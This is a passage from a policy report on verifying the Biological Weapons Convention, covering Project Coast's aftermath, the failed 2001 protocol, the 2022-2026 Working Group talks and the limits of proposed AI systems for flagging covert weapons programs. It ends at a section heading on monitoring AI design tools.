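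The acquittal is much weaker evidence about whether the program existed. In a February 2000 ruling, Hartzenberg recorded that both sides agreed Basson had orders to develop offensive and defensive chemical and biological warfare capabilities. In its BWC declaration for that year, South Africa still reported no offensive biological program.

In 2005 the Constitutional Court held that Hartzenberg had been wrong to throw out the charges of conspiring to murder people abroad, but prosecutors did not bring them again. The national medical council found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013. A high court set those proceedings aside in 2019 over concerns about bias on the panel. In September 2026 the Southern Africa Litigation Centre protested against a public event at which Basson was to talk about the project (*SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses*, 2026).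 It said the allegations might amount to war crimes or crimes against humanity if the proper proceedings established them.

### How far the case generalises

Satellites would probably have done little to expose the program, because RRL was a modest group of laboratories on farmland and did not need a large factory. The same would be true of any program that aimed to kill individuals, but less so of one preparing for war. RRL did consider a larger plant in the late 1980s. One of its microbiologists said that consultants from a British engineering company drew up the plans, and that managers then dropped the idea for lack of money. A larger plant would have needed more staff, equipment and help from outside firms, any of which could have given the program away.

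The money trail existed because the program used private companies, whose managers could grow rich and whose foreign banks kept records. A program funded entirely through a ministry, as most of the Soviet one was, gives investigators fewer financial leads. When foreign banks are involved, however, investigators abroad can follow the money without waiting for a change of government. Swiss authorities arrested Basson in 1993 over forged bonds and closed the case a year later because they could not prove that he had known about the forgery. They had little reason to ask what kind of project the money was for, and would have needed someone in intelligence to tell them.

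The end of apartheid only partly explains how the truth came out. The fraud inquiry and the first diplomatic protests came before the 1994 election, and Mandela's government later rehired Basson and left the misleading declarations in place. But the transition did provide a commission and prosecutors who could demand evidence from former generals in public. Russia also changed its government, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet program, but no Russian court or commission has opened the program's files in this way.

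Gould and Folb found no record that anyone had destroyed RRL's collection of germs. The microbiologist who looked after it said he had given it to the head of research, who he believed would destroy it. Some of the two men's former colleagues thought that other scientists might have taken samples for their own research.

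## Attempts to add verification to the treaty, 1991 to 2026

In the 1990s South Africa gave other BWC members two different accounts of its biological program, and no international body was responsible for checking either. The treaty's negotiators had left out verification, meaning agreed procedures for gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its promises. Many governments in 1972 thought biological weapons had little military value, and the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. Members have tried to add verification twice, first between 1991 and 2001 and again since 2022.

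### The experts' 21 measures

In September 1991, a month after UN inspectors began looking for biological weapons in Iraq, the treaty's members set up a group of government experts, later known as VEREX. They asked the group to examine possible verification measures only from a scientific and technical standpoint. Governments disagreed about whether to have verification at all, and a technical study let them start work before settling that question.

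VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 measures. For each one, the experts considered what information it would produce, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets. The table groups the main measures and gives an example of each kind from the earlier cases.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Where something similar mattered |
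|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Publications, laws, trade data | Sales of growth media to Iraq |
| Exchanging data | Declarations, notifications | Iraq's 1991 list of civilian sites |
| Watching from a distance | Satellites, aircraft, observation from outside a site | U-2 flights over Iraq |
| Visiting and inspecting | Interviews, checks of equipment and records, sampling, medical examinations | Staff at Koltsovo who admitted to smallpox work |
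| Continuous monitoring | Instruments or resident inspectors | UNSCOM's monitoring teams in Baghdad |

The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough and that combinations would work better. UNSCOM soon illustrated this in Iraq when it compared growth-media sales, stocks and hospital use, because none of the three figures would have revealed much alone. Sampling alone would have misled inspectors at Al Hakam in 1991, where negative results helped persuade them that the plant was harmless.

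Combining methods only helps, however, if they can fail for different reasons. The inspectors at Al Hakam took samples and examined the buildings, but they misread the buildings too because they expected Western safety standards.

VEREX's report, finished in September 1993, concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty and that effective verification "could reinforce the Convention", according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Richard Guthrie, the analyst who produces CBW Events and has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, points out that members have not thoroughly examined the science of verification since VEREX. The list of measures therefore predates cheap DNA sequencing and the commercial sale of detailed satellite images.

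### The draft protocol

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the treaty. Talks began in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages.

Under Tóth's text, each government would have declared its biodefence work, its high-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain work with listed agents. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites, with advance notice. The visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, not to search for weapons.

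A member that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation. Inspectors might then have gone at short notice to a suspect laboratory, even an undeclared one, or to the scene of a suspected attack or suspicious outbreak. A council of member states would have had a say in whether the investigation went ahead, but no single council member could have vetoed it. In principle, a government could have used this procedure for an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

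Several governments tested such visits on their own territory. Britain ran practice inspections at government and company sites in the early 1990s, and Canada and the Netherlands ran one at a vaccine plant. They reported that inspectors who could tour a site, question staff and read records could judge fairly well whether the site matched its stated purpose. Companies could protect most secrets by covering equipment or withholding some documents. They worried more about sampling, because a sample of a production strain might reveal a firm's most valuable property.

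These trials were a good test of how much trouble inspections would cause an honest company, but not of whether inspectors would catch a dishonest government, because every host cooperated and had nothing to hide. The best evidence on detecting deception came from Russia and Iraq, where hosts had cleaned up sites and prepared false explanations. Visitors to Russia saw through many of the explanations within days, but inspectors in Iraq accepted some for years.

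### Why the United States rejected it

President George W. Bush's administration took office in January 2001 and reviewed the draft that spring. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the draft and that no amendment would make it acceptable.

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not make it easier to tell whether a state was complying with the treaty. So many civilian sites had dual-use equipment that declarations could cover only a small share of them, and a cheating government could do the work at an undeclared site. The protocol could also harm states that complied. Declarations and visits might show an enemy which diseases American biodefence was not ready for, and inspectors might learn the secrets of the American biotechnology industry, the world's largest. American drug companies had disliked the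 idea of such visits since Russian experts toured two Pfizer sites in 1994. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, because some treaty members wanted it to limit those controls.

European governments and many American arms control specialists disagreed. They said the protocol was meant to deter cheating and make it harder, and that nobody had promised it would catch every offender. A government with a secret program would have to lie in writing every year and prepare its staff for visits, and each lie would give investigators something to check. The chemical industry had been subject to international inspections since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Critics of the American position also complained that American negotiators had spent years pressing for fewer and weaker visits and then objected that the text was weak. In September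 2001, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects that the government had not declared, and some critics suspected that protecting such projects was another motive for the American objections.

Iraq's history supports part of each argument. UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice and still needed almost four years to break down Iraq's denials, so a small team on a short, announced visit would probably have achieved much less. But Iraq had listed Al Hakam as a civilian site in May 1991, and this false entry drew inspectors' attention to a plant that no intelligence agency had named. A cheating government may prefer to declare a plant under a cover story, because it would look much more suspicious if outsiders found it undeclared. The United States was right that the protocol could not have verified compliance with any confidence, but its case that declarations and visits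 would add nothing was much weaker.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so it could not adopt the text over an American objection. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without an agreement. Members then settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects. According to CBW Events, some delegates had wanted to keep negotiating without the United States in 2001, and they could have done so if not for the consensus rule.

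### Yearly declarations

The yearly reports called confidence-building measures (CBMs) are the treaty's only formal transparency tool. Members agreed on them in 1986 and last revised the forms in 2011.

Smith and colleagues found that 136 of the 189 members submitted at least one report between 2020 and mid-2025, but only 60 did so every year. Of the 53 that submitted none, 35 had never sent a report and 18 had stopped before 2020.

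The number of reports members submitted each year rose to 106 in 2023, the first total above 100, then to 113 in 2024 and 122 in 2025. The fall to 100 in 2026 may partly reflect late submissions, since the 2025 total had reached only 101 by mid-August.

The main problem is that nobody checks the reports, and better participation would not solve it. The Soviet Union and South Africa both used them to deny offensive work. At the August 2025 session described by CBW Events, delegates broadly accepted that the reports could build trust but were not designed for judging compliance. Several supported making the reports compulsory. Bhutan's delegate said that small states mostly lacked staff and money, not political will, so a stricter rule might turn some honest governments into violators. Asking for more detail could also discourage states from reporting at all.

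### Investigating an alleged attack

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The General Assembly set out this power in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can report a suspected attack. The Secretary-General can then send a team of experts and have samples tested, choosing the experts and laboratories from lists of government nominees.

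The Secretary-General decides whether to open an inquiry, so a permanent member of the Security Council cannot veto it. But investigators still need permission to enter the country concerned. A UN group that investigated yellow rain in 1981 and 1982, before the present mechanism existed, could not visit Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. The UN has since used the mechanism to investigate alleged chemical attacks, most recently in Syria in 2013, but never an alleged biological attack.

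The mechanism also covers only the use of biological weapons, so it would have given the UN no authority to examine Biopreparat's institutes or Al Hakam, where the offence was making them. Some delegates in Geneva nevertheless value it highly and have said that nobody should alter it until the BWC has a working verification system.

### Complaints between members

A member that suspects another of developing or producing weapons has to rely on Articles V and VI. Russia invoked both in 2022 when it accused the United States of such work at laboratories in Ukraine, but the consultation ended without consensus and the Security Council rejected an inquiry.

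The only earlier formal consultation, in 1997, had ended in much the same way. Members met to discuss Cuba's accusation that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest. The British diplomat who chaired the meeting later reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. In both cases, members heard the two governments' accounts but had no inspectors to send and no agreed standard for weighing the evidence.

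Russia has continued to pursue its complaint about Ukraine by proposing that the CBM forms cover military biological work that a state carries out on another state's territory. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again said that such work by several countries raised serious questions, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The proposed change has some merit whatever one thinks of the accusation, because a declaration would put the sponsoring government's account on record. But Russia is asking other states for more openness than it offers, since it has kept foreign visitors out of its own military biological sites.

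### A new working group

The review conference of December 2022 was the first real chance in 21 years to take up verification again. Members set up a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. It covers seven subjects, including scientific developments, confidence-building measures (CBMs), and compliance and verification. The conference also decided to develop two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to organise international cooperation and assistance.

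The cooperation body matters to the verification debate because Article X gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries see this right as what they get in return for joining the treaty. They are reluctant to accept more scrutiny without more help, and some consider export controls and sanctions a breach of the article. Exporting countries want to remain free to refuse sales that might assist a weapons program. Negotiators have linked the two proposed bodies so closely that members are unlikely to adopt one without the other.

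The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a first combined draft in July 2025. It would set up another group, open to all members, to examine "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures", but it would not create a verification system. The group would meet for 20 days a year and consider the political, technical, legal and financial sides of each proposal. The treaty's secretariat estimated the cost at about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 percent of the BWC's annual budget.

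In August 2025, delegates agreed on the rough outline of a future verification system, in which governments would collect information and send declarations to an international body for evaluation. Most delegates thought the system should cover laboratories, production plants and collections of dangerous microbes. Delegates disagreed about what should happen after the evaluation, and some were uneasy about letting the body use open sources, which could range from journals to satellite images.

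They also had not agreed on how much verification would be enough. Guthrie notes that doubling the money for inspections does not double confidence that a state is innocent, whereas doubling the money for training courses might produce twice as many trained people.

### The objections

Negotiators began going through the draft line by line in December 2025 and had formally agreed on about half of it by the end of that session. The agreed share, including passages settled only informally, reached 75 percent in February 2026 and 93.5 percent in August. These figures overstate how close the talks were to success, because agreement on each passage depends on members accepting the whole report, and negotiators had left the hardest disputes until last.

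CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describe the main disagreements. The table combines them with those of 2025.

| State | Main positions |
|---|---|
| United States | Limit the verification talks to Articles I and II; questions about the phrase "legally-binding"; no money for the cooperation fund from donors outside the treaty |
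| Russia | Add military work abroad to the CBM forms; restrict the role of observers at meetings |
| Iran | Treat all seven subjects equally; leave developments with a large chemical element to the chemical treaty |
| India | Apply any verification to all members equally and without discrimination |

The United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. This has a practical advantage, because these are the promises that a covert program breaks. But other delegations pointed out that the treaty also prohibits other acts, such as helping others to get weapons, which Article III bans. Some also wanted verification to cover Article X, so that they could challenge a refusal to export. That would open sellers to investigation as well as suspected weapons makers, and exporting countries would be unlikely to accept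 it.

The dispute over whether verification should be legally binding is older. Some delegates insist that verification can work only if it binds everyone, and China similarly called for a binding protocol in a November 2025 policy paper. Others would add voluntary measures, such as reviews by foreign experts, to binding ones. Their opponents see voluntary measures as a distraction, but a trial visit can show negotiators what a future inspection would involve. The practice inspections of the 1990s did this for the protocol, and some delegates have suggested holding new ones.

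India's objection is easier to address, since few governments would openly defend a discriminatory system. Iran's proposal about chemistry could do more damage. If the chemical treaty's members took the same view of developments with a large biological element, work that combined the two sciences might fall outside both treaties, which Guthrie warns would leave an enormous loophole. Toxins illustrate the danger because they are chemicals that the BWC already covers.

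According to Guthrie, Iran has long focused on the substance of the proposals, while Russia has relied on procedure. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference to adopt the two new bodies. It also disputed the rights of observers at the annual meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which prevented any substantive discussion. In December 2025 it spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was stalling until time ran out.

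American policy has changed too. In 2022 the United States supported Chinese-backed guidelines on scientists' conduct, but by December 2025 it would not endorse them. After President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the treaty, American negotiators also questioned parts of the verification text.

### The consensus rule

The Working Group can adopt its report only by consensus, meaning that no member actively objects, which gives each of the 189 members something close to a veto. Meyer describes consensus as finding a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. The rule is useful because a verification system would be of little use if the states most in need of checking had voted against it and stayed out.

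Meyer tried to limit this power in December 2025 by adopting Canada's suggestion to leave out any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told the delegations, adding that they were not in the Security Council. The rule saved time on minor changes but could not stop one state from rejecting the final report.

Members have also argued about whether the new verification group should take every decision by consensus. Guthrie observed that some of the few states pressing hardest for consensus had recently blocked agreement. In 2001 the United States benefited from the consensus rule, so a government's opinion of it may depend largely on whether it expects to be outvoted.

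### A scientific advisory body

Work on the planned science body has progressed further than work on verification. Review conferences are supposed to consider new technology, but they take place only about every five years. At the August 2026 session, Meyer mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between what the technology could do and what governments understood about controlling it.

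The body would have two levels: a Review Group open to experts from all member states, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 members serving as independent specialists. It could also set up temporary groups on particular subjects. In August negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation.

Governments would nominate the specialists, which makes their independence harder to guarantee. Delegates have discussed declarations of interest but have not agreed what to do about a false one. Some also want the body's reports to reflect a consensus, although many of them would accept a report that set out differing opinions. Including those differences seems essential, because if every expert had to approve every sentence, one government's nominee could keep out an inconvenient finding.

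A scientific body could advise on whether a test or sampling method was reliable, which might keep future inspectors from trusting a negative result, as earlier inspectors did at Al Hakam. Even a good one could not decide whether a particular state was breaking the treaty. Mexico proposed that the verification group use the scientific body's findings, but delegates could not agree on the wording in December 2025.

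The body's choice of subjects could also matter. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture and materiel. The Soviet program had a large branch for crop and livestock diseases, which a system limited to human disease would have missed.

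### December 2026 and after

By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed on the section on confidence-building measures and almost all the passages on what the verification group would discuss. They had set aside the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, and had not settled all the wording on sanctions or the funding for the cooperation body.

The Working Group opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, still without an agreed report. The session was due to close on 11 December (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). In a video message on the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He reminded them that the treaty has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated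 mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The annual meeting of members, planned for 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

That conference would have to approve the report before anything in it took effect, and governments could reopen the text there. The new verification group would then probably work until the following review conference, due in 2032, and members might begin to negotiate a binding agreement only after that. Guthrie reported in December 2025 that others at the talks expected a new organisation to take a decade or more, even if negotiations started immediately.

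If the Working Group fails, governments may be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. It has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance every security measure with one on cooperation. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, and secret production by states has been the hardest activity to detect.

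## Using AI to look for weapons programs

President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead enforcement of the BWC with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since.

AI can help analysts search far more material than they could read themselves. It is much less clear that AI could distinguish a weapons program from lawful research, or that an accused government would accept the result.

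### The pledge and what followed

Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, analyzed Trump's speech in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The passage on biological weapons took less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech. Trump left his script to talk about nuclear weapons and the promise and dangers of AI, but he added nothing about the treaty or how to verify compliance. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

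American officials said more in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event beside the annual meeting of BWC members. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He also thought it could help detect an attack early, trace its source and improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might possibly support verification measures one day, but did not connect the two when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. Officials from three other departments spoke mostly about uses such as drug development and tracking pandemics. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how they would make sure the system worked and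 keep people's confidence in it, the officials avoided the questions.

Zanders had expected a working paper, or at least an explanation of what the United States meant by verification, and got neither. His expectation was reasonable, since the Working Group had spent the previous week drafting a mandate for new verification talks and would have paid attention to American ideas. Most of DiNanno's suggestions could still be useful, but for helping honest governments fill in forms rather than for catching dishonest ones.

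James Revill, who works on weapons of mass destruction at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, wrote in October 2025 that the plan would face several technical difficulties, according to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025). In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024), he pointed out that analysts now have open-source methods that negotiators lacked in the 1990s, but that a gap remains between what is technically possible and what governments will accept.

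Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment thought such objections were well founded but that diplomats were paying too much attention to them. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) argued that the speech mattered mainly as a political signal. An American president had supported the treaty, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel wanted other members to give the United States a reason to stay interested, for example by letting it supply American AI tools to poorer countries under the treaty's promise of cooperation. He also warned that the opportunity was already fading because nobody had followed up.

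By the following spring, that warning looked justified. American negotiators had questioned parts of the Working Group's verification text in December, and in March 2026 Smith and colleagues reported that BWC members had not moved beyond exploratory discussion of AI-enabled verification.

### How a system would work

The United States has not described its system, so the best guide is what outside specialists have proposed. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reviews the data that such a system could use. It draws on a workshop with more than 30 experts. The table lists the main kinds of data.

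| Data | What analysts could learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly BWC declarations | Laboratories, vaccine plants and biodefence work that a state admits to | Nobody checks them, and many are not public |
| Scientific papers and patents | Who works on what, and with whom | Secret work may never appear |
| National trade statistics | How much of a product a country imports | Broad categories, and no names of buyers |
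| Shipping records | Sellers and buyers of individual shipments | Coverage and cost vary by country |
| Satellite images | New buildings, security and traffic | They rarely show what a building is for |

After collecting the data, the operators would have to link records about the same person or institution. An author's address on a paper, a buyer on a shipping record and a building in a photograph may all belong to one laboratory. Linking records is difficult because shipping clerks might record "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." as "Big Tech Electric". A model can compare addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. But if it confuses two scientists who share a name, it will report a suspicious connection that does not exist.

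The next step would be to look for anomalies. Stiefel and colleagues suggest using machine learning to work out what ordinary research looks like in each kind of data and flag departures from it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives the examples of a sharp change in what a laboratory buys and a sudden drop in papers from an institute that normally publishes.

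One simpler check would be to have a program compare a government's declarations from different years and list the contradictions. This would have immediately caught the contradiction between South Africa's two declarations, though any diplomat with both documents could have caught it too.

Iraq's huge purchase of growth media in 1988 might have stood out in trade statistics, which have a category for such media, but only to an analyst who knew how much hospitals normally use. Without that figure, the purchase would have looked like a large import by a country with many laboratories and clinics.

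Finally, the system would pass its flags to human analysts, who would look for innocent explanations, such as a new vaccine plant or an extra zero in a customs record. If they found none, a government could ask the state concerned about the flag. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) likewise concludes that AI can support analysis but cannot replace human judgement about whether a state is complying.

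The main obstacle is probably a lack of clear evidence, rather than the quality of the AI. Smith and colleagues found that public AI assistants often gave wrong answers about which goods need an export licence, because control lists have several layers of conditions and exceptions. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. But even a model that made none could not detect a laboratory that left no trace in the data, or distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project if the available facts fitted both equally well.

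### Trials in the nuclear field

The best-documented trial of this approach dealt with nuclear trade. In a two-year project, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American non-profit that analyses data on conflict and security, tried to find unknown front companies using only public shipping records (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021, *Signals in the Noise*).

Following trading relationships worked better for finding new suspects than checking shipments against the product categories on export control lists, which were too broad to be of much use. Analysts started with companies that governments had already named as buyers for a country's weapons program, identified the foreign firms that had supplied them, and then looked for other buyers in the same country that used the same suppliers.

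C4ADS had tried this on Pakistan, starting with 55 known buyers and 36,000 shipments. It identified 3,080 new entities of concern. During the research, the US government added at least six of them, which C4ADS had rated particularly high-risk, to its export control list. But 3,080 is far too many to investigate closely, and some may have bought only ordinary goods from popular suppliers.

The joint project then used machine learning for two tasks.

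| Task | How the model worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find more shipments by known companies | Used addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names | About 12,000 extra shipments, up to twice as many as before, and 200 hours of analysts' time saved |
| Find unknown companies | Learned what ordinary trade looked like and picked out shipments that did not fit | 50 leads from 4.3 million records; the United States listed at least four of the companies during the project |

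In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, the first model flagged 46. Analysts checked them in about an hour and found that only two were mistakes. But the model was searching for companies that governments had already named, which is much easier than finding an unknown program.

The second model was an autoencoder, which learns to compress records and rebuild them. The team trained it only on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons program, so it made larger errors when rebuilding records unlike those. Analysts then examined the records with the largest errors. One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a nuclear research and enrichment site. It had no visible presence online or in corporate registers, and it had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring devices. The manual search had missed it because it had never traded with a company on the original list.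 During the project, the United States took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

Arterburn and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the method produces useful leads. They cannot know how many illicit companies the models missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against. An official listing also does not prove guilt, though it does mean a government found the case serious enough to act on.

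Finding biological programs this way would be harder than finding nuclear ones. Nuclear programs need some specialised goods that only a few suppliers make, while many companies make growth media and fermenters, and many ordinary customers buy them. Analysts of biological trade would also have fewer known buyers to start from. In May 2024, for example, American sanctions over Russian chemical and biological weapons named only seven organisations.

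A project at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory came closer to what biology would need, because it tracked knowledge as well as goods. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2023) combined nine public data streams, totaling about four terabytes, to track how expertise relevant to nuclear weapons develops around the world. An analyst could use this to see which countries are becoming more capable. But capability is weak evidence of intent, which is also a problem with several of the State Department's published charges.

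Researchers have also explored machine learning for nuclear safeguards, the international checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Smith and colleagues cite a project to identify objects and movement in surveillance video. A model can save inspectors hours of watching, but nuclear inspectors already have cameras inside the plants, records to compare with the footage and the right to return, none of which BWC members have agreed to.

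After Trump's speech, NTI announced that its biology team was pursuing a pilot. Stiefel and colleagues had recommended a two-stage pilot the month before, in which experts would first find out which public data are useful for detecting weapons work, and only then test AI on them. This order is sensible because a model trained on uninformative data would still produce flags. In a March 2026 review of the field, Smith and colleagues described the use of AI to detect biological weapons programs as largely untested.

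### Why most flags would be wrong

Because weapons programs are rare, even a good indicator flags mostly innocent states, and the problem is worse for individual facilities. Suppose the world has 10,000 biological facilities, 5 of which do illicit work, and a test catches 80 percent of the illicit facilities but wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag 4 illicit facilities and about 100 innocent ones, so a flagged facility would have only about a 4 percent chance of being illicit.

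Analysts could then run a second test of the same quality on the facilities that the first one flagged. The table shows how much the results depend on whether the two tests are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

| Stage | Illicit facilities | Innocent facilities | Chance that one is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
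| Flagged by the first test | 4 | About 100 | About 4% |
| Flagged by both, if the tests are independent | 3.2 on average | About 1 | About 76% |
| Flagged by both, if the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 3.2 on average | About 50 | About 6% |

If two independent tests both flag a facility, it deserves serious attention. But if the second test repeats even half of the first one's false alarms, it adds almost nothing. Requiring both tests to flag a facility also means missing more of the 5 illicit ones, about 1.8 on average instead of 1.

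Independent tests are hard to find, because a new vaccine plant might look suspicious in trade data, job records and satellite images for the same innocent reason. Curveball's many reports were mistaken for confirmation from several sources. An AI system could repeat that mistake on a larger scale if it counted ten news articles based on one government's accusation as ten pieces of evidence.

The 80 percent and 1 percent in the example are guesses, and they would be hard to replace with measurements. To measure how often a model catches illicit facilities, its developers would need many confirmed cases with the kind of data the model uses. Few weapons programs are confirmed, and the best-documented ones ended before most records were digital. The false alarm rate would be easier to measure, because developers could run the model on laboratories that outsiders know well.

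People have often been wrong about biological weapons too. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a survey of 44 countries suspected of seeking them since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program, 3 only considered one and 18 probably never had one. So the suspicions were right about half the time, which is much better than 4 percent. But the comparison makes people look more accurate than they were, because the survey could not include programs that nobody ever suspected. It also covers whole countries, which are easier to judge than single laboratories.

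Someone would also have to deal with the false alarms. A hundred might be manageable if the model ran only once. If it ran every month and made new mistakes each time, analysts would face about 1,200 a year. The BWC's support unit has four staff, who already organise the meetings and handle the declarations.

### Missing and false data

An AI system would have much more information about open countries than closed ones. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that 74 of the 113 declarations counted in the support unit's 2025 report were restricted from public view. BWC members might let an official system use them, but an outside group would have to work with the other 39. Secretive countries also make fewer papers, patents and company records public, so a model would have fewer chances to find something odd there and might mostly flag governments with little to hide.

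Analysts could try to correct for this by treating missing data as a warning sign, but missing data was hard to interpret even in the Soviet case. Many governments publish or declare little because they lack staff and money. Even a sudden drop in papers may only mean that an institute has lost its funding or its best scientists.

Some of the data would also be false. Iraq gave UNSCOM documents that officials had "recreated", and Project Coast left a misleading paper trail in the accounts of its foreign companies. A rival could plant records to make an innocent state look guilty. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends regularly trying to fool the system and randomly checking its results. Arterburn and colleagues advise combining trade records with sources that are harder to manipulate. Both precautions would help, but neither could rule out deception by a government that controls most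 of the records about its own institutes.

### Who would run it, and who could object

A government that suspected the system's operator of bias would have little reason to accept its flags. Georgetown Security Studies Review expects many states to resist a system controlled by the United States or a single company. Fluegel's proposal may have the same problem, since American tools that keep the United States interested in the treaty might also make other members distrust the results. Stiefel and colleagues would prefer to keep the data in a neutral repository, ideally under an international organisation, with agreed rules on who may see which data.

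Rich countries would also have an advantage. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers, and needed engineers to clean them and specialists to interpret them. A small state accused on the basis of such records might be unable to check whether the model had confused two companies. Smith and colleagues argue that members should treat digital skills and equipment as part of the cooperation the treaty promises. Their case is strong, because a government that cannot examine the evidence can make little use of a right to challenge the result.

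An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes that the operators tell the state about the concern, explain their reasoning and give the state time to reply in writing. If questions remained, members could turn to consultations under Article V of the BWC. This would be fairer than a public accusation. However, both formal consultations so far ended without a conclusion, and Smith and colleagues note that the BWC has no body or agreed procedure for judging an AI-generated analysis. They fear that introducing one now could deepen disagreements instead of building confidence.

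The same article in the Georgetown review suggests starting with a voluntary one-year trial that uses declarations and public data. The trial would be judged by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions states asked and resolved, how many states took part, and whether they found the process fair. These are good measures of whether governments would tolerate such a system, but they would not show whether its flags were right, so a trial should also include some laboratories whose work independent experts already know.

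### Why a flag needs an inspection

AI may help investigators decide where to look, but the evidence they need is usually inside the laboratory. Stiefel and colleagues list what a visiting team could compare with the laboratory's stated purpose, including notebooks, purchase records, stored microbes, waste and staff interviews. Some of this evidence could also clear an innocent laboratory. For example, if a model flagged a large order of growth media, inspectors might find most of it still in the storeroom and records showing that the rest was used to make vaccines.

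Inspections can also fail. UNSCOM's teams walked around Al Hakam in 1991 and accepted for years that it might be a civilian plant. If an AI system had flagged that the plant's purchases did not fit animal feed production, they might have been more persistent. But the missing growth media became powerful evidence only because inspectors could weigh what was left, question officials and test each excuse. A foreign analyst with only the import figures would have had good reason for suspicion but no way to confirm it or rule it out.

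BWC members have no right to send inspectors, even after a well-founded flag. The UN Secretary-General's power to investigate covers only the use of biological weapons, and Stiefel and colleagues suggest extending it to their development and production. Investigators would then have a mandate to follow up a serious flag, but they would still need the accused government's permission to enter unless members agreed otherwise.

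## Monitoring how states use AI design tools

A state that used AI to design a biological agent would probably leave some traces before it grew the agent. It might send requests to a company's servers, apply for access to a restricted model, buy computer chips or order synthetic DNA. Companies already record some of these steps, mainly to stop individuals and small groups. These records could occasionally help expose a state program, but a government can do much more of the work without outside suppliers than an individual can.

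### What the tools can do in late 2026

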